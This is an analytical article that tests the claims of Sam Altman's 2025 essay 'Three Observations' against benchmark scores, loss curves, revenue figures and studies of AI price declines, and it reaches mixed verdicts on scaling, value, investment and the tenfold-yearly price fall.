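# Sam Altman's "Three Observations" (2025): checking its claims about AI scaling, prices and agents

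## What Altman claimed, and what would count as right or wrong

Sam Altman published "Three Observations", a short essay on the economics of artificial intelligence, on his personal blog on 9 February 2025. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He still held that job in December 2026, when *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (Moore, 2026) reported remarks he made at an Amazon Web Services conference. In the essay, he makes three numbered claims: that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of the resources put into it, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He then sketches AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps with limited human input.

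The post went up at 21:05 UTC, late evening in Paris, shortly before the AI Action Summit began there. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) says that heads of state, companies and researchers were to meet on 10 and 11 February. Two days before the post, OpenAI (2025) had announced that it would bring its "AI Economics" event series to the summit. Altman may have written with the summit in mind, but that is a guess. In *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler at first suspected a link to OpenAI's Super Bowl advertisement, and thought that this personal post read rather like an official company one. OpenAI had a stake in the argument. BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025) notes that the essay appeared during a large fundraising campaign, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown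 ChatGPT-like abilities at much lower cost.

### The three observations

In Observation 1, which is about scaling, Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The main resources he lists are data, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and inference compute (the computation used each time a trained model runs, including its reasoning before an answer). He adds that the gains are "continuous and predictable", and that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its resources, are accurate over many orders of magnitude.

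Under a log relation, a model's score keeps rising with resources, but each tenfold increase in resources adds the same number of points. Suppose a $10 million model scores 100 on some scale and a $100 million model scores 110. A $1 billion model should then score 120 and a $10 billion model 130. Doubling the budget adds about three points at any level, so those three points cost an extra $10 million when starting from the $10 million model and an extra $10 billion when starting from the $10 billion model.

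Testing this requires a scale for intelligence, and Altman doesn't name one. The best candidate is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI explains that the method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams by estimating both the difficulty of each exam and the ability of each student. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale at 130 points for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.

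Any such scale has two difficulties. The spacing of the scores depends on the statistical model behind them, so ten points near the bottom need not be the same gain in ability as ten points near the top. Changing that spacing would preserve the ranking of models but not a straight-line relationship with the log of compute. The second difficulty is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. This progress is part of the reason a 2026 model beats a 2023 model, and Altman's formula has no term for it. Plotting ECI scores against release dates therefore cannot settle Observation 1. The scores have to be compared with resources, ideally among models built with similar methods.

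Observation 2, on prices, is the only one of the three that includes a rate. Altman writes that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months", and that "lower prices lead to much more use". He supports the rate with a 150-fold drop in price per token between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He compares it with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months; that is about 1.6-fold a year. The blog's feed carries an update stamp from December 2025, but the wording of Observation 2 matches the copy that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) made on the day the essay appeared.

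A token is the unit of text that companies use to measure and price AI use. OpenAI puts it at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Sellers usually charge one price for input, the text that goes into the model, and a higher price for output. For reasoning models, output includes reasoning that the user never sees. A blended price averages the two prices, with three parts input to one part output. For example, a model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a blended price of $4 per million tokens.

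The fixed-capability price fits Altman's phrase "a given level of AI". It is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a stated benchmark score. Price per token doesn't measure this, because a company can sell a cheaper model that is also weaker, or a stronger one at the old price. The result may depend on the choice of benchmark and score.

Observation 3 reads: "The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." Intelligence increases linearly when it rises in equal steps, say ten points at a time. If value grew exponentially, each step would multiply it by the same factor. Super-exponential growth means the factor keeps rising.

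Altman needs the stronger word, "super-exponential", because of Observation 1. If every ten points take ten times the resources, value has to rise more than tenfold per step to grow faster than resources. For example, if the first step doubles the value of AI and later steps multiply it by 8, 32 and 128, value is up 512-fold after three steps, while resources are up a thousandfold. After four steps, value is up about 65,000-fold and resources ten-thousandfold. If the multiplier keeps growing without limit, value always overtakes resources eventually, but possibly only at a level of spending nobody can afford.

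Altman concludes from Observation 3 that there is "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". But he gives no unit for value and no figure for the curve. The scale problem also applies here, because stretching the intelligence scale can turn a super-exponential curve into an ordinary exponential one. Observation 3 is therefore the hardest of the three to test. Investment is easy to count, but a rise in it shows what investors expect, which is weaker evidence than value already produced.

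### Agents and the year 2025

The passage on agents is unnumbered and separate from the three observations, but it starts almost directly below the third, so readers can easily mistake that observation for a claim about agents. Altman writes in this passage that OpenAI is starting to roll out agents, "which will eventually feel like virtual co-workers", but he gives no date by which they will. BGR noted that the company had released two agents, Operator and Deep Research, in the preceding weeks.

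His main example is a software engineering agent. He asks the reader to imagine that it can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would not have the biggest new ideas, would need a great deal of human supervision and direction, and would be "surprisingly bad" at some things. He then asks the reader to imagine a thousand or a million of these fairly junior colleagues, and similar agents in every field of knowledge work. In the near term, he expects life to go on mostly as before, with people spending their time in 2025 mostly as they did in 2024.

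The date comes from another post, "Reflections", which Altman published on 6 January 2025 (5 January in California). He wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025, and that they might make a material difference to what companies produce. Some coverage replaced "may" with "will". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* opened with the prediction that agents "will" join the workforce by 2025, and VentureBeat used "will" in a subheading directly above Altman's original wording. Fortune (2025) kept the "may". A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport quoted the sentence in full in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* and called it "a bold prediction".

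Read literally, "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, and a handful of working agents would be enough to count as the "first". The claim that agents would materially change the output of companies, in the plural, is harder to meet. A fair test is whether that happened by the end of 2025, with some credit to Altman for having hedged. The forecast is compatible with his later caution about daily life, since a few firms could change a good deal while most people noticed nothing.

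For the software engineer, a closer measure is the time horizon, devised by the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is measured. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have an agent attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for two hours.

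Altman's "couple of days" is about 16 working hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks.

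Even below the limit, the estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end is longer than Altman's two days of work. METR also cautions that a 50% success rate is too low for handing over many kinds of work. Equal multiples of task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found the tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

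METR's older tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike a co-worker's usual work. Tests on real assignments better measure whether agents are "virtual co-workers". Hong (2026) ran one at Epoch AI, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six models met the standard the group expects of its own employees.

### From wording to test

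Altman writes the three observations in the present tense, as descriptions of what the industry had already seen. Data from before February 2025 can confirm or correct those descriptions. But he also writes that the effects on society will be significant if the observations "continue to hold true", and most readers have taken them as predictions. Only data from after February 2025 can test them as predictions, so the fall in price from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, which Altman already knew about, doesn't count.

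The table states each claim in a form that could be proved wrong. Some thresholds are judgement calls. "About 10x" a year clearly includes an eightfold fall in price and excludes a twofold one. A range of fivefold to twentyfold seems generous but is still narrow enough to be useful. Over the 22 months from February 2025 to December 2026, a fivefold yearly fall compounds to about 19-fold and a tenfold yearly fall to about 68-fold.

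| Claim and wording | Measurable version | Data that test it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 1: intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" | With similar methods, each tenfold rise in training or inference compute adds about the same number of ECI points | ECI scores set against compute estimates; one model run with different amounts of reasoning | The gain per tenfold rise keeps shrinking, or varies too much for any straight line |
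| Observation 2, price: "falls about 10x every 12 months" | The fixed-capability price falls fivefold to twentyfold a year | Price lists matched to benchmark scores | Falls of less than fivefold a year at most capability levels |
| Observation 2, use: "lower prices lead to much more use" | Token volumes rise strongly after price cuts, beyond what better models explain | Sellers' usage figures | Use stays flat where prices fall and quality does not change |
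| Observation 3, value: "super-exponential in nature" | Each equal gain in ECI multiplies economic value by a larger factor than the last | AI revenue and productivity studies, set against ECI | The factor stays constant or shrinks |
| Observation 3, investment: no reason for exponential growth "to stop in the near future" | AI investment keeps growing by a similar percentage each year after February 2025 | Companies' capital spending | Spending levels off or falls |
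| Agent forecast ("Reflections"): in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | By the end of 2025, agents measurably change the output of several companies | Company results, controlled studies, surveys of business use | No such change shows up in any of these by then |
| Software agent: most of a junior engineer's work, "eventually" | An agent reliably completes most such tasks of up to about 16 working hours | Time horizons; tests on real assignments | Nothing yet, for want of a date; a long stall would weaken it |

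It is too early to check two further claims. Near the start of the essay, Altman writes that in a decade everyone on earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. Near the end, he writes that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025. BGR misprinted 2035 as 2025 in the second passage, which made a ten-year forecast look like a forecast for the coming months.

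## Testing the claims about scaling, value and investment

Observation 1 implies that intelligence is expensive, and Altman uses Observation 3 to justify the expense. If I is intelligence, R is resources and a is a constant, Observation 1 can be written as I = a·log R. Solving for R gives R = exp(I/a), so each equal step in intelligence multiplies the resources required by the same factor.

If value grows exponentially with intelligence, V = exp(b·I), then substituting the first formula for I gives V = R^(ab). Doubling resources then doubles value if ab is 1, quadruples it if ab is 2, and raises it by only 41% if ab is ½. A company in the last case should still invest, but only until another dollar brings in less than a dollar. A steep enough exponential would therefore justify ever larger budgets, even without super-exponential growth.

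That last formula no longer includes intelligence (I), so the curve of value against resources is the same whatever scale is used for I. Figures on money and compute are therefore enough to test the case for investing, but testing Observation 1 requires a scale for intelligence.

### Choosing a scale

The scaling laws that Altman cites predict pretraining loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published the best-known early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In that version, loss follows a power law in training compute C, L(C) = (C₀/C)^α, where C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. Later versions add a minimum loss because no model could predict text perfectly.

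At that exponent, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12, so each tenfold increase produces a smaller drop than the last. Intelligence therefore doesn't follow Altman's formula if it is measured by loss. But the logarithm of the loss falls by the same amount each time, so defining intelligence as minus that logarithm gives his formula exactly.

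Loss figures for leading models used to be secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed loss, or equivalently perplexity (the exponential of the loss), as a shared measure of progress. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news's summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, which come from text in OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

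Epoch AI found that the record ECI score, by contrast, has risen in a nearly straight line since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. It found a rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. The trend line was at 168 that week, and the top of its 90% prediction interval was about 174.

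A log law predicts a straight line over time if resources multiply by a steady factor each year. The change of slope in 2024 is harder to explain. Either resources began to multiply much faster or each multiplication began to add more points. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the industry's acceleration was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic went through a similar one only in late 2025. On that reading, each company sped up when it changed its method by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

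METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, and Epoch AI takes its logarithm to get a roughly straight line. Altman could be about right if we measure intelligence by that logarithm, but not if we measure it by the time horizon itself, which grows far faster than the log of resources.

The ECI data also allow a direct comparison of scores with resources, because developers often release one model in several sizes. The models in such a family are trained with nearly the same methods and amount of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the amount of text times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a model with ten times the parameters took about ten times the compute. The last column below is calculated from Epoch AI's scores using that assumption.

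| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Increase in compute | ECI points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5 to 3 | 6-fold | 20.0 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 to 32 | 11-fold | 12.0 | 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 to 13 | 1.9-fold | 7.3 | 27 |
| Llama 2 | 13 to 70 | 5.4-fold | 8.0 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 to 70 | 8.8-fold | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 | 5.8-fold | 3.5 | 5 |

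In all three families, the gain per tenfold increase shrinks as the models grow, which is weak evidence against Observation 1. The scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for the smallest Qwen model is 63 to 99 points, and the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 falls within the interval for the 405-billion-parameter version. The developers also enlarged these models without adding text, and data is one of the resources on Altman's list. Raising one resource while holding another fixed usually brings diminishing returns.

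### Better methods on the same compute

Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

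The Japanese site oaoage reproduces several of his examples in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on an index called AECI whose values are close to Epoch AI's. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

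The contrast is larger over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss. Their ECI scores differ by 27 points. The loss data have problems. The test set is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that time, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Even so, the error would have to be large for pretraining to explain the 27-point gap.

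Kaplan adds that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish wrote on X that many took far fewer, the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had typically guessed too high, so anyone who tested Observation 1 by plotting scores against public compute estimates was using inflated figures for some of the best models.

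Altman's formula needs another term to allow for this: I = a·log(A·R), where A is the efficiency of the methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a company trains one model a year and always uses 5×10²⁵ operations, after one year its new model matches what the old methods would have produced with 3×10²⁶ operations, and after two years with 1.8×10²⁷. If a tenfold increase in A·R adds 18 ECI points, the company gains 14 points a year without using any more compute, which matches Epoch AI's entire trend. If a tenfold increase adds 5 to 12 points, as it did for the larger models in the table, the company still gains 4 to 9 points a year.

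The sixfold figure is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public recipes and public datasets of 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together that is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and left out reinforcement learning, so the result probably understates progress at the leading companies. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help only at scale. For example, a design might save almost no compute on a small training run but three-quarters of it on a very large one. The gain then depends on both the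 method and the budget, so no one can divide it between A and R.

Altman counts data as a resource, whereas most researchers count better data as algorithmic progress. If the 12-fold gain in Patel and Han's result is moved from A to R, his formula explains a good deal more. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers find better methods by running experiments. A company can spend more and more on those experiments while holding the compute for each final training run flat.

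The evidence supports a modest version of Observation 1. If methods stay the same, more resources bring steady but diminishing gains, which a logarithm roughly describes over a limited range. But the formula leaves out improvements in methods, which probably explain most of why the models of 2026 are so much better than those of 2023.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Altman's formula covers the resources used to "train and run" a model, and the best public evidence on running came from OpenAI itself. When it introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, the other against inference compute. Both axes were logarithmic and both sets of points rose in roughly straight lines, just as Observation 1 would have it. (Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so neither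 line can go on for ever.)

Ord found that it took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. In the notation above, the slope a is half as large for reinforcement learning, and a single "log of resources" does not capture that difference.

A developer also pays for reinforcement learning once, but for inference at every use. If the original reinforcement learning cost $100,000 and each answer costs one cent, scaling up the training 10,000-fold costs about $1 billion, while scaling up inference 100-fold adds 99 cents to every answer. The training is therefore cheaper only after about a billion answers. If Ord's reading is right, it will be harder for developers to buy intelligence once and then sell it cheaply.

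Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the analysis of OpenAI's loss curve, replied that the data are thin and that methods have improved since. Both points seem fair, because the charts cover one model and one kind of test and cannot show how efficient later training became. OpenAI's top score on the ECI rose from 143 with o1 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro a year later, while its pretraining loss hardly moved, so reinforcement learning and inference were still producing gains. But the companies have not published how much compute those 12 points took, so the gain could have come from better methods that needed little extra compute or from large increases in compute along Ord's shallow slope.

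Hardware may lower the cost of inference in the meantime. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw computing capacity, measured in arithmetic operations, grew 2.6-fold.

### Investment

Altman's statement that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop "in the near future" has held up well. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Spending grows more slowly than capacity because each unit of capacity gets cheaper. If the unit price fell by a third a year, for example, spending would rise by about two-thirds a year.

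Company accounts show a similar trend. Alphabet and Meta together reported capital spending of about $92 billion for 2024 and $164 billion for 2025, an increase of 78%. Early in 2026 they told investors to expect between $290 billion and $320 billion for that year, a further increase of 77% to 95%. Most of this money goes to data centres and their servers, though not all of it is for AI. Extrapolating the trend in capacity to 2027 gives another 2.5-fold rise in quarterly installations, assuming that investors keep supplying the money.

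None of it shows that the investment is profitable. Altman helps direct some of this spending and raises money for it, so his forecast was partly a statement of intent.

### Revenue as a stand-in for value

Nobody measures the "socioeconomic value" of AI directly. Revenue is the closest measure with regular figures, and OpenAI's figures go back far enough for a rough test. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (January 2026). *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion by the end of November 2026.

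Over the same period, the record ECI score rose from 126 at the end of 2023 to 143, 155 and then 174. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of about 1.9 per ten-point gain in the first interval, 2.6 in the second and 1.6 in the third. For Observation 3 to hold, these factors must keep rising. Three data points from one company can hardly show whether they do, and an error of three points in an ECI score would change each factor noticeably.

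The test that does not require a scale of intelligence gives a more favourable result. Friar also reported that OpenAI's computing capacity rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. Revenue rose tenfold, so the exponent ab was close to 1, meaning that revenue grew roughly in proportion to resources. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a company whose sales are growing will also buy more computers to serve its customers.

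Revenue figures from autumn 2026 are less favorable to Altman's claim about value. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion was roughly unchanged from two months earlier, although the record ECI score jumped during that time and the company describes its revenue as "rapidly growing". Many outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing or adding the two companies' revenues is therefore misleading unless one first corrects for this difference.

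Revenue can understate or overstate value. It leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay, including everything they gain from free versions. If competition pushes prices down, customers may get more while sellers take in less. Falling prices for a given level of AI can therefore hide growth in value, and businesses may use more AI even when their spending on tokens is flat. Revenue can overstate value because it does not subtract harm to third parties. It also includes money that customers merely moved from another supplier, and sales below cost, where investors in effect pay part of the customer's bill.

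Some results that support an optimistic view hardly appear in sales figures. GPT-4's loss was 0.91. According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If a fall in loss that looks modest can turn a chatbot into a machine that settles open problems, value may well rise very steeply as loss falls. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. His objection weakens Altman's word "predictable" more than the claim about value.

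OpenAI's accounts support the sceptics. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. This loss is compatible with Observation 3 if the largest gains in value are still to come, as investors in a growing company usually hope. But sales do not yet pay for the spending, and if revenue stays flat while capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, outside investors will have to cover a gap that widens every quarter.

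## Testing the claim that prices fall tenfold a year

Published prices don't match the one example Altman gives in *Three Observations*, a 150-fold drop in price per token from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Epoch AI's table of blended prices lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024, a fivefold drop.

Altman probably meant GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Its price of about $0.26 was 143 times less than GPT-4's, which is close to his figure of "about 150x". Its input tokens cost 200 times less and its output tokens 100 times less, so he may have averaged the two.

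The example also depends on the mini being as good as GPT-4, and by most of Epoch AI's scores it was. The mini got 48% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, against 23% for GPT-4. It had a higher rating in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models, and it at least matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. But it scored 4.4 percentage points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, according to Live in the Future, so it could not quite replace GPT-4 for a buyer who wanted broad factual knowledge.

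Even with the right model, the example doesn't give a tenfold rate. A 143-fold fall in 16 months is about 40-fold a year, while the fivefold fall to the full GPT-4o is about fourfold a year. Altman may have taken his rate from elsewhere. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* cites a calculation by the investment firm a16z that the price of GPT-3-level ability fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.06 in late 2024, a thousandfold fall in three years, or tenfold a year.

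### The price of a fixed score

The fixed-capability price gives a better test. Tracking it means listing every model that reaches the chosen score, with its price and date, and keeping only the models that set a record low price. If the price falls from P₀ to P₁ over t years, it falls by a factor of (P₀/P₁)^(1/t) per year.

GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU at $37.50. The lowest price for that score then fell to $15 with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, $7.50 with GPT-4o in May 2024, $2.19 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ten days later, and $0.18 with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 5 February 2025. Overall, the price fell 208-fold in 1.9 years, or about 17-fold a year. Epoch AI gets about 16-fold a year by fitting a line through all the record lows instead of comparing only the first and last. If the price had fallen 1.6-fold a year, the pace of Moore's law as Altman states it, it would still have been about $16.

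The result depends heavily on the end date. Gemini 2.0 Flash came out four days before Altman's post. The day before its release, the cheapest qualifying model in the table cost $2.19, and the same calculation would have given a 4.5-fold fall per year. Prices for a fixed score fall in steps, so a rate based on one score and a short period can be far too high or too low.

### Four estimates

Epoch AI repeated this exercise for 21 score thresholds across six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. The 900-fold figure deserves little weight because it seems to be extrapolated from only seven months and four models, over which the price of matching GPT-4o on the same benchmark fell 63-fold. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest falls will persist.

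Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens. The team, based at MIT, multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

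log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

The logit, ln(s/(1−s)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient β₂ measures how cost changes over time for models with the same score. For instance, a β₂ of −1.67 a year means cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

That was roughly their result for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5. For AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, they found an 11.7-fold yearly fall (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real faults in open-source software, they estimated a 4.7-fold fall from 13 data points, with an interval from 0.68 to 32. That interval includes factors below 1, which would mean prices rose, so the software result is inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

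Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, gives one example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Denain roughly estimates the overall trend at 5- to 10-fold a year.

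Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell much more slowly. He sorted 62 list prices for input tokens from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers and fitted an exponential curve to each tier. The price halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier, 1.55 years in the middle tier and 3.59 years in the flagship tier, though the flagship curve hardly fitted the data.

| Study | Item priced | Period | Yearly fall |
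|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A full benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Epoch AI (Denain) | Output tokens needed for 27% on FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | About 5-fold |
| Du | Input tokens in each price tier, at any quality | 2020 to 2026 | 1.2- to 1.9-fold |

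### Why the estimates differ

Du defined his tiers largely by price, so they do not hold quality fixed. A flagship model costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so one that drops to $4 leaves the tier, and the tier's curve misses the price cut. His curves therefore can't test Observation 2. He also reports that cost at equivalent quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. That is 143-fold in two and three-quarter years, or about sixfold a year, close to the MIT estimate.

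Part of the gap between Epoch AI's and the MIT team's results comes from the choice between measuring price per token and cost per task. In Denain's example, the number of tokens fell almost ninefold but the cost fell only threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much as an o4-mini token. The price per token would have shown a rise even though the buyer saved two-thirds. More often, price per token overstates the savings, because reasoning models can have cheap tokens but use many of them. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so a blended price, which gives most weight to input, will exaggerate the savings on reasoning.

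How fast prices fall depends even more on the level of the score. The MIT team found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band, about the pace of Moore's law. Usually only one large, expensive model reaches a new score at first. Competition then lowers the seller's margin, and developers train small models to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation. Once small models have matched the score, there is less room to cut prices further.

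Competition can't keep lowering prices indefinitely by shrinking profit margins. Providers of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, have little room for a markup, so their prices should follow costs more closely. On AIME, those prices fell 4.7-fold a year, against 11.7-fold for all models. If the difference reflects shrinking margins, the AIME rate could fall by well over half once margins stop shrinking. On GPQA Diamond, the rates were much closer, at 4.6-fold for open-weight models and 5.3-fold for all models.

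The periods differ too. Epoch AI's data include the first two years after ChatGPT, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

All of these estimates except Du's tier curves probably overstate how capable cheap models are. Denain warns that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle. In nine of Epoch AI's 21 series, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, set the last record low price, at $0.12. By those scores it equals GPT-4o in science and mathematics at about a sixtieth of the price. But it sets no record in the series based on Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers. The price of a given level of AI for real work has probably fallen more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

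### Prices since the post

Nearly all of Epoch AI's data predate February 2025. They support Altman's rate as a description of the past, and if anything suggest that prices fell faster. One could test the rate as a forecast by taking a score that only the best models reached in February 2025 and checking whether a model in December 2026 reaches it at 1/68 of the price, or 1/19 for the more lenient fivefold rate.

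OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest public models at the time, cost $15 per million input tokens. Starting from that price, a model of equal ability should now cost $0.22 at Altman's rate or $0.79 at the fivefold rate. But DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had similar ability, and Du lists it at $0.55. If R1 counts as matching o1, the targets drop to $0.008 and $0.03. The cheapest of the 318 models whose prices Du collected in March 2026 cost $0.01, so at Altman's rate a model as capable as o1 would have to cost less than any of them. The starting price therefore depends on the benchmark. If R1 scores one point below o1, the starting price stays at $15, and the targets are 27 times higher than if the two tie.

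The studies above end about a year before December 2026, so they can only show whether prices were on course. Denain's example falls entirely after the post and starts from a score near the frontier of April 2025. At that pace, prices would fall about 20-fold over 22 months, just past the lenient threshold and far short of 68-fold. The study by Gundlach and colleagues covers ten months before the post and nine months after it, and its central estimates fall on both sides of the fivefold threshold.

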